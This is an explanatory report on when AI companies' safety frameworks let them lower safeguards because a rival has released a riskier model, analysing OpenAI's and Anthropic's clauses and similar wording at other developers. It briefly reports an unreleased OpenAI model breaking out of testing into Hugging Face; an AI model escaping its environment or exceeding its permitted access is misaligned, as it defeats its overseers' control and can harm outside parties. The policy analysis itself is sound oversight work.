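# When an AI company may lower its own safety requirements because a rival has released a riskier model

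## Company safety requirements and how risk is measured against a baseline

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company must have before it develops or releases such a model. These safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who can access it, and securing its weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several smaller developers have safety frameworks.

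A framework mostly covers the company's own models, but other companies release models too. Suppose a company requires a safeguard that stops people from using its model to help make a biological weapon. A rival then releases an equally capable model without that safeguard, perhaps as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. People whom the first company turns away can now use the rival's model, which raises the question of whether the company still needs its own safeguard.

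Several companies have left themselves room to consider competitors' models when they assess risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the London nonprofit GovAI, counted thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

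The question of when a company may lower its safety requirements matters partly because safeguards use computing power and can delay releases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work consumes. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A company that pauses releases has to decide what it will do if its rivals continue.

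### How a safety framework works

Risk assessment starts with a threat model, which describes how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm (or how the model could cause it unprompted), what tasks that would require, and where the model would help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, described in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) how developers build threat models from expert consultations, forecasting studies, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies.

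OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the remaining steps. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas in which a model might contribute to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

In each area OpenAI sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. The "Critical" threshold covers unprecedented dangers, such as a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse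 before it releases a model that reaches High, and must already have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. If those leave doubt, it runs slower tests, such as laboratory studies and attempts by experts to misuse the model. At this stage, the testers use a version that hardly ever refuses, because refusals would hide some of what the model can do. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to draw them out.

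If the model is over the threshold, staff list the ways the planned release could lead to the harm, match safeguards to each, and measure how well those safeguards work. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges whether it is low enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but the framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree.

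On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation, its first, in *Path to Astra*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had by then also decided to rewrite its safety framework, which it thought no longer fitted the systems it was building. A safety requirement can therefore restrict a company quite tightly in a particular case even though the company can change it.

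Most of these requirements began as voluntary promises. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that this framework committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so.

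California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both. It covers harms from any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its policy as a voluntary framework.

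### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk that a model, or the whole industry, poses. Marginal risk is the risk with a model minus the risk in some comparison situation, called the baseline.

There are decent reasons to measure the risk a model adds, called marginal risk, rather than the total risk. People tried to make biological weapons and break into computer systems long before language models existed, so it would make little sense to attribute all of that danger to a new model. Total risk is also hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, provided that companies state the increase as an amount of harm rather than a percentage. Percentages can mislead because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths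 than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Subtracting a baseline works less well for dangers that AI creates. A world without AI has no risk of an AI system escaping its developer's control, so there is nothing to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes an exception for loss of control for this reason. For other risks, it first estimates each step of a harmful scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add.

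The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Williams and colleagues list four:

- Human performance. Testers ask whether the model does a task as well as a person would. This measures ability, and it takes a further argument to get from there to danger.
- The world at an earlier date. If the date falls before modern AI systems, this is a pre-AI baseline. OpenAI's "tools available in 2021" is one, and Google DeepMind similarly measures added harm from biological and other weapons against a world without generative AI.
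- The company's own previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.
- A competitor's model. When the comparison takes in the most dangerous models already available, it is a post-AI baseline.

Sources use the term "marginal risk" differently, which can mislead readers. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts "static historical standards" with "marginal risk assessments", which implies that only a comparison with the present ecosystem is marginal. In the more common usage, which Williams and colleagues follow, a comparison with the tools of 2021 is marginal too. The 2021 baseline is fixed, whereas a post-AI baseline moves every time somebody releases a more dangerous model.

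Suppose untrained people make 1,000 attempts a year to complete a dangerous piece of laboratory work. A company has a new model, and its policy requires a safeguard if the model would add more than ten successes a year.

| What the people attempting it can use | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Tools from 2021 only | 10 |
| Those tools and a rival's model without the safeguard | 50 |
| All of that and the company's new model without the safeguard | 52 |

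The new model accounts for 42 extra successes when measured against the pre-AI baseline (52 minus 10), so the company clearly needs the safeguard. It accounts for only two when measured against the post-AI baseline (52 minus 50), so the company does not need it. Both calculations are correct and describe the same situation, in which 52 people succeed.

The example also shows why a company might think its safeguard is futile. If the rival had released nothing, the safeguard would have prevented 42 successes a year. Now it prevents two, because the other 40 will happen with the rival's model anyway. (This relies on a strong assumption, that everyone who wants the rival's model knows about it and can use it.) If a third company then starts from 52 and adds two more, its model will look harmless too. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern,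 in which each new model seems safe enough while the total climbs to a level nobody would have accepted at the outset.

The post-AI comparison still has some value. An open-weight model that only replicates abilities already cheap and easy to get adds very little risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats that as a legitimate finding, though one that cannot establish how much harm the model might do later. The pre-AI baseline has its own weakness, because a standard fixed in 2021 does not account for later changes unrelated to AI.

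Companies also differ in when they take rivals' models into account. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the High threshold for biology by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot bring the model back under the threshold. Rivals matter only later, when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards suffice. The group then also considers the risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same threshold, and any public evidence of how those developers protect them. Microsoft, according to the excerpts that Williams and colleagues collected, considers available open-weight models earlier, while deciding what level of dangerous capability its own model has. A rival's release could therefore keep a Microsoft model below the threshold, in which case the company would have no requirement to lower and outsiders would see no decision to question.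 *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* adds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

### Reasons for lowering a requirement

A relaxation is a company's decision to lower one of its own safety requirements. Not every relaxation has to do with rivals.

Sometimes a company drops a safety requirement because it concludes that the requirement was unnecessary. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, reasoning that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. It kept other rules against political manipulation, so the change partly moved the subject to other policies, but its reasoning was about the risk itself and not about what other companies were doing.

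A company may also lift a restriction because it has found a better safeguard. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It built stronger isolation and reviewed the paused work case by case, letting some of it resume under the new controls, which arguably gave better protection than before.

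The case is different when a company lowers a requirement because a rival's conduct has made the safeguard seem futile, since the company's own model is as dangerous as before and the safeguard works as well as it did. One way to identify such a case is to ask whether the company would still want the change if the rival withdrew its model. OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion and for letting the isolated research resume would still apply, but a claim of futility would not.

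In practice, companies can fail to separate learning that a precaution was excessive from responding to competitors. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind reserved the right to adjust its recommended security levels "if our understanding of the risks changes". Its first example was a model whose abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security, which is a comparison with competitors.

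Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may fear that stricter safeguards will put them at a competitive disadvantage, although none of the frameworks they examined gives this as a reason. A company can believe that its safeguard has become pointless and also be glad to save the money, but only the belief is a claim about risk that evidence could support or refute.

A marginal-risk clause lets a company lower its safeguards when another developer's model already poses the risk. There are three main positions on whether a company should have one. OpenAI keeps its requirements but allows itself an exception under stated conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moves towards disclosing the company's risks instead of fixing every requirement in advance. The third position is that a company should never lower its safeguards because of a rival. The disagreement is about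 whether a company can verify that a rival's release has really changed the risk, and whether it can show that lowering its own safeguard would not raise the overall risk of severe harm. It is also about whether permission to relax lowers standards across the industry, and what it would take for outsiders to believe the company's account.

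## The case for a conditional exception: OpenAI's tests and similar clauses

Safeguards use computing power and can also hinder legitimate users. Before it released Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It also planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. A company accepts these drawbacks because its safeguards prevent harm. If a rival's release makes the safeguards futile, the drawbacks continue without that benefit.

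In cybersecurity the safeguard could even make things worse. Suppose criminals use a rival's open-weight model to look for flaws in hospital software. The hospital's own security staff want to find those flaws first, but the better-protected model they use refuses the request or stops halfway. The safeguard then hinders the defenders and does nothing to the attackers. (A company can reduce this problem by vetting defenders and giving them fuller access, as OpenAI does through a programme called Daybreak Blue. So the example is partly an argument for better-targeted safeguards, and only partly one for weaker safeguards.)

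Williams and colleagues, who criticise the practice, agree that it seems intuitively reasonable for a company to scale back its safeguards when a similarly capable model has no equivalent protection. They note that people sometimes make a similar argument in biosecurity, that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add fairly little risk. But those laboratories operate under strict regulation that AI companies mostly don't face.

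Another argument for an exception is that a company can break a promise never to relax its safety requirements, because the promise is self-imposed. Under pressure from a rival, its leaders might interpret a threshold generously, rewrite the policy, or ignore it without telling anyone. If the company has instead written down when it would relax its requirements, before it had a particular model to sell, outsiders at least have stated conditions to hold it to.

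OpenAI's history gives this argument some support. Its first framework, from 2023, had no provision for competitors' models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". That rule looked stricter than the present one, but OpenAI replaced it with a new version in April 2025. A flat prohibition therefore doesn't guarantee much either. The case for an exception then depends on whether its conditions are strict enough to stop a company from relaxing its requirements merely for convenience.

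### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI set out its exception in section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, which is only a few sentences long. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model that reaches OpenAI's High or Critical threshold, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires, provided that it does the following:

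- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- shares information to validate that its safeguards are more protective.

The exception covers only the affected capability area, so a rival's careless release in biology gives OpenAI no reason to relax its cyber safeguards. But the exception has no end date, and OpenAI does not promise to restore a safeguard if the rival withdraws its model or protects it better. This is odd, because the justification depends on that model remaining available.

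To show that a rival's model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI would need roughly the evidence it requires for its own models. It could gather most of this evidence itself if the model were open-weight, since it would have the parameters and could train the refusals away. With a closed model, it would have only the public product and whatever the rival has published. It would also have to find out what safeguards the rival uses, including monitoring that users never see. OpenAI does not define "rigorously" or "comparable", and it does not say who must do the confirming.

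The clause is also broader than the argument for it, because a rival can trigger it just by developing a model. If a rival builds a dangerous model but doesn't release it, the public gets no new help from it, and OpenAI's refusals prevent as much misuse as before. In the framework's change log, OpenAI describes the clause as dealing with a rival that "releases" a system, so it probably had release in mind.

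On the day it published the framework, OpenAI described a stricter test in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising to "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" before adjusting anything. The framework itself only requires OpenAI to confirm that another developer has behaved in a certain way. It mentions the effect on risk only as something that "could" follow.

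A rival could easily meet the framework's description without changing the risk much. Suppose it releases a model with High capability and poor safeguards, but sells it only to forty large companies it already knows well. OpenAI could confirm that the rival had released such a system, which is what the framework requires, but not honestly confirm that the risk landscape had changed.

The condition about overall risk partly makes up for this difference. OpenAI would still have to judge that lowering its own safeguard was harmless, and in the case of the forty customers it should conclude that it wasn't. However, it only has to "assess" this, whereas it must "rigorously confirm" what the rival did. OpenAI therefore needs stronger proof of the rival's behaviour than of the safety of its own change, which seems the wrong way round.

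The announcement is stricter only in some respects. OpenAI left out the promise to share information, and wrote that it would keep safeguards "at a level more protective" without saying more protective than what. The framework is the actual policy, so its wording presumably governs where the two documents differ.

**Overall risk.** For this test, OpenAI would have to compare the risk if it keeps its safeguard with the risk if it lowers it, counting the rival's model in both cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts at dangerous laboratory work, 50 succeeded with the safeguard kept and 52 with it lowered. OpenAI has not published a figure for how large an increase must be to count as meaningful, so outsiders can't tell whether two extra successes would qualify. This is a common weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25% on defining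 how much risk it would tolerate, and found that thresholds often relied on subjective words without measurable conditions. OpenAI does put numbers on how bad an outcome must be to count as severe harm, but those numbers don't limit how much more likely the company may make it.

Those numbers also set a high threshold. A relaxation that led to several more cyberattacks, each costing a few billion dollars, might not increase the risk of severe harm as OpenAI defines it, because each attack would fall far below that threshold. Such attacks would still fall under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which has a much lower threshold and no marginal-risk clause. Under that framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Using the exception in one framework would therefore not automatically exempt the company from the other.

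OpenAI's clause also does not distinguish between the safeguards it requires against misuse by people and those it requires against harm that a model causes on its own initiative. The argument from futility fits misuse, because a criminal whom one model refuses can try another, but it fits the second kind of harm badly. If OpenAI's own model breaks out of a test environment, as happened in the Hugging Face incident, a rival's lax security does not reduce the damage. OpenAI would therefore have to rely on its assessment of overall risk to rule out relaxing the second kind of safeguard.

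**Public acknowledgement** is the easiest condition to meet. OpenAI promises only to "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment", and one sentence in a system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model, would arguably be enough. The present tense suggests the statement should come at about the same time as the change, but OpenAI sets no deadline. A useful acknowledgement would name the safeguard, the models affected and the rival's model, and would appear before the change took effect.

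OpenAI has accepted a firmer duty to publish any material change to its Frontier Governance Framework, along with the justification, within 30 days of making it. That duty does not cover individual decisions under the Preparedness Framework. A relaxation during development could be especially hard to see, because OpenAI's general promise to publish its findings applies to major deployments, and the next one might be months away.

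OpenAI says its condition of staying more protective than the rival is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." The condition would help in one situation, where two companies both follow it. Neither could then become less protective than the other, so they could not keep lowering their safety requirements in response to each other.

Safeguards are hard to compare because they differ in kind. In an appendix, OpenAI lists several ways of measuring its own, including how much effort skilled testers need to get past them, how quickly staff fix a known weakness, and how well identity checks stop banned users from returning. One company might do better on the first measure and worse on the other two, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would decide whose safeguards were more protective.

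When the rival's model is open-weight, its safeguards are easy to compare with OpenAI's, but the condition requires very little. Anyone who downloads the model can train away its refusals, and its developer cannot monitor how they use it, so almost any safeguard on a closed model is more protective. The condition would therefore restrict OpenAI least when it responds to an open-weight release, the kind that most strongly supports the argument that keeping its own safeguards is futile.

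OpenAI promises to share information to validate "this claim", which grammatically refers to the claim that its safeguards are more protective than the other developer's. It does not promise evidence that the rival's model crossed a threshold or that the overall risk will stay about the same, although the justification for relaxing its requirements depends on both findings. It also doesn't specify whether the information would go to the public, a government or other developers.

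Running the same attacks against both companies' products, preferably with outside testers, would give good evidence for the narrower claim. OpenAI already compares its own models this way. In one set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. A similar comparison between OpenAI's models and a rival's would be informative, though it would cover only refusals.

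OpenAI did not clarify in the framework or the announcement how far the exception extends for Critical models. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This goes slightly beyond the text, which is about lowering safeguards and still requires OpenAI to keep them stronger than the rival's. But the 2025 framework had no detailed safeguards for Critical models, and its guideline was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified some. OpenAI lists that halt among its safeguard guidelines, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the company might "adjust" it too, in which case Fortune was close to right.

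### Relaxing without using the exception

OpenAI may not need section 4.3 to respond to a rival. Under section 4.2, which governs ordinary decisions, the Safety Advisory Group already considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are enough.

Suppose the group is reviewing a biology model whose monitoring misses some dangerous conversations. It might send the plan back if no other company had such a model, but if a rival model without safeguards were already available, it might decide that the remaining risk was small by comparison and recommend release. OpenAI would then have accepted weaker safeguards because of a rival without formally changing the level it requires, so on a literal reading none of the conditions in section 4.3 would apply.

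The standard of evidence is also lower. The group reviews other companies' deployments and "any public evidence" of their safeguards. It does not have to confirm anything rigorously or show that OpenAI's model is better protected than the rival's.

The framework can also be read more favourably. OpenAI wrote a special provision for rivals with weak safeguards, and someone applying the framework in good faith might conclude that any relaxation prompted by such a rival has to go through it. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the baseline should make a decision stricter or more lenient. The existence of one dangerous model could be a reason for more care with the next, particularly if people can combine the two. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning and any other decisive context. If a rival's model was decisive, the published account should include that, although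 OpenAI may summarise or redact it.

Still, the text allows the less favourable reading, and outsiders would struggle to notice if OpenAI adopted it. OpenAI warns readers not to treat the framework's illustrative lists of safeguards as a definitive checklist, so there is often no fixed level against which to measure a reduction. OpenAI could close most of this gap by adding one sentence that commits it to applying the section 4.3 conditions whenever it accepts a set of safeguards that it would have rejected if not for a rival's model.

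### Who would decide

OpenAI has no separate procedure for using the exception, so its usual one presumably applies. Under that procedure, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

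The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse those decisions. However, OpenAI does not need the committee's approval before relaxing a safeguard.

The chief executive can also approve changes to the framework, subject to the same board oversight, and so could remove the conditions if they became inconvenient. This weakens the argument that written conditions bind a company better than a flat rule does, because although they make a departure easier to recognise, they are no harder to amend.

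The decision would also depend on the staff who test models and write the reports that the group reads. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute about whether OpenAI still has a dedicated team for this work. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained.

### Clauses at other companies

Other companies' frameworks also have clauses about rivals, with fewer conditions or none. The table gives the wording that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so some of the wording may have changed.

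| Company and version | Wording | What a rival's model could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Whether Google DeepMind adopts its own protocols |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security may change if a model is not "meaningfully different" from public models with weaker security | How strongly it protects the model's weights |
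| Meta, February 2025 | A threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model" | Whether a model reaches the critical threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Added capability over existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models" | What level of dangerous capability a model has |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "Uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools" | Whether a model reaches the threshold, if existing tools include AI models |

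Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had no such clause about competitors' models. The February 2025 version had a very broad exception, which could apply if other companies had not adopted similar protocols, even if they had released nothing dangerous. Google DeepMind removed that line in September but kept the reasoning behind it, writing that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them.

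The September wording on security may describe the best example of a futile safeguard. If people can freely download a model that does everything Google DeepMind's can, a thief has little reason to steal Google DeepMind's weights, and expensive protection against theft achieves little. But the wording refers to publicly available models with weaker security, which could include a closed model whose weights are badly guarded but not yet stolen. In that case, protecting Google DeepMind's weights still matters. The EU's code of practice may draw a similar distinction. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing companies to compare themselves with open models when they set security measures, but consider it unclear whether companies may do so for other safeguards.

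Taken literally, Meta's definition has a strange consequence. A model is critical only if the harm would not occur without it. If a second company develops a model that could enable the same attack, the first model stops being critical, because the attack could happen without it. The second model is not critical either, for the same reason. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, and Meta may well not apply it this literally.

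Amazon's wording is the least clear. Its only example of an existing tool is internet search, so Amazon might not have had competitors' models in mind.

Under Meta's wording, and possibly Amazon's, as under Microsoft's, a rival's model can keep the company's own model below the threshold, so the company has no departure from its requirements to acknowledge. OpenAI's terms are vague, but its clause is better for outsiders because it treats a response to a rival as a departure from the company's normal requirements and obliges OpenAI to acknowledge it. Among the companies that Williams and colleagues examined, only Anthropic, in its 2025 policy, attached comparable promises to its version of the clause.

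### Whether the clause is still in force, and whether anyone has used it

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment and to suit more capable models. The announcement did not mention the marginal-risk clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke at a briefing that day of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". The company evidently expects rivals to reach a similar level of capability, which is the situation the clause addresses.

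OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework yet, so the clause appears to remain in force unchanged. In May, when it published its framework for legal duties, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company still applied it in September, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9. On November 18 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of how it contains, tests and monitors its models.

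In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. Astra reached that level before the update, so OpenAI now has a Critical model and still has the exception it wrote before it had one.

There appears to be no public case of a company invoking a marginal-risk clause to lower a safeguard. When OpenAI explained in September why Astra was ready for release, it argued that the model's safeguards were sufficient and did not rely on its own clause.

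The absence of known cases is decent evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, because using it properly requires a public acknowledgement. It is much weaker evidence that section 4.2 and the wording at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have gone unused, because a rival's model could influence a decision there without any announcement. Revisions to the policies themselves raise a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment.

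## The case for disclosure in place of fixed requirements: Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic publishes a change log with its Responsible Scaling Policy and explains its larger revisions, so outsiders can follow how the policy's provisions on competitors have changed. The 2023 version had an exception for emergencies, which Anthropic replaced a year later with a clause much like OpenAI's. In February 2026, it dropped that clause and many of the fixed requirements the clause had qualified. It now promises to explain its risks publicly, and to say so if it goes ahead partly because rivals already pose the same risk.

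### How the wording changed

The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely soon, when AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would have consulted governments first and made its case publicly as far as possible. A commercial rival with poor safeguards would not normally have qualified.

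The October 2024 version was much more permissive. It applied if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because it would add only a little to the risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective than the rival, although OpenAI later did. Williams and colleagues note that both companies justified their clauses with the same argument from futility.

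Anthropic kept the clause through two revisions in 2025 and removed it in the rewrite of February 24, 2026. It has since amended the new policy four times. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's earlier policy required it to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that this was the wrong aim for a single company, because the total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused to build better safeguards while others carried on without them, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

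Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it gave up a commitment because it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for. Acting early has some merit, since a company that waits until a reckless rival is overtaking it will have to write its rules under pressure. However, Anthropic has dropped the commitment before outsiders can check whether its prediction was right.

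When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with competitors. Its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but this did not show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also been slow to act.

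Finally, some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which described its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". That standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards to be easy to achieve, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

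A company that can't build a safeguard it promised can still keep its promise by stopping. Anthropic's case therefore depends on the argument about rivals, which is the reason it gives for not stopping.

This is an argument against pausing, but it doesn't justify relaxing every safety requirement. A company can keep its biology filters on, for example, and still be among the leading developers. Anthropic's policy mostly reflects this difference between pausing and other safety measures. For each dangerous ability, the company lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do.

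Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against its models helping people make known biological or chemical weapons. These include classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers in real time), vetting of users who need exemptions, and security for the model's weights. This plan does not depend on what rivals do. Under the 2024 clause, a rival's unprotected model could have given Anthropic a reason to weaken these protections, so the 2026 policy is arguably stricter in this area than the one it replaced.

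The two lists differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model be able to make a strong case that even a leading state couldn't steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends safeguards that hold against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plans include experimental security projects, detailed logs of AI development, which AI systems would check for problems, and more thorough audits of its models' behaviour. The company could do all of this and still be unable to show that a state couldn't steal its model. It says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

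Many of the plans are also softer than the old requirements. They appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" and promises to grade itself on. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of these goals. One was to launch the experimental security projects, which is much easier than achieving the security those projects are meant to provide. The company replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

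### What Anthropic must disclose

The main source of accountability in the new policy is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, the company must estimate the risk that remains with its safeguards in place and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. The company must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other developers' systems.

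More requirements apply if Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk. Anthropic must then describe:

- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or developing more advanced ones
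- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

A Risk Report normally needs approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the board. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, which requires no board approval.

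Anthropic only has to explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead are worth the risk, while OpenAI, under its clause, would have to show that going ahead would leave the overall risk of severe harm about the same. Anthropic could therefore release a model that made a catastrophe somewhat more likely, provided that it said so and its board and the trust agreed. The policy also doesn't define "high" risk or a "major" role, and the company decides whether its own reasoning meets those descriptions.

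Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines absolute risk as the risk there would be across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the earlier laboratory example, the new model added only two successes to those that a rival's model already allowed. If every developer released a model like the new one, about 50 people would succeed each year instead of 10. Under this definition, Anthropic would have to report the larger increase and could not make its model look harmless by pointing to the rival's.

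The board and the trust may approve a decision months after the company made it, because they approve the Risk Report, which does not accompany each release. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, but the policy lists the disclosures about competitors only among the contents of a Risk Report. A strict reading would require approval before the company acts on the argument about competitors, but the text doesn't say so.

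Anthropic also does not have to get an external review just because it relies on marginal risk. It must get one only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress and is likely to speed it up further.

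Suppose Anthropic had a model that was dangerous in biology but could not automate AI research. It might decide that the industry-wide risk was high and release the model anyway because similar models were already available. It would have to make the four disclosures to the public and would probably need approval from the board and the trust, but no outside expert would have to examine its reasoning. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to ask for a review, but it does not have to.

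Even a required review might come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. It hopes reviewers will finish before the board and the trust consider the report, but does not yet require this.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out three situations in which competitors' behaviour would commit Anthropic to do more.

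| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
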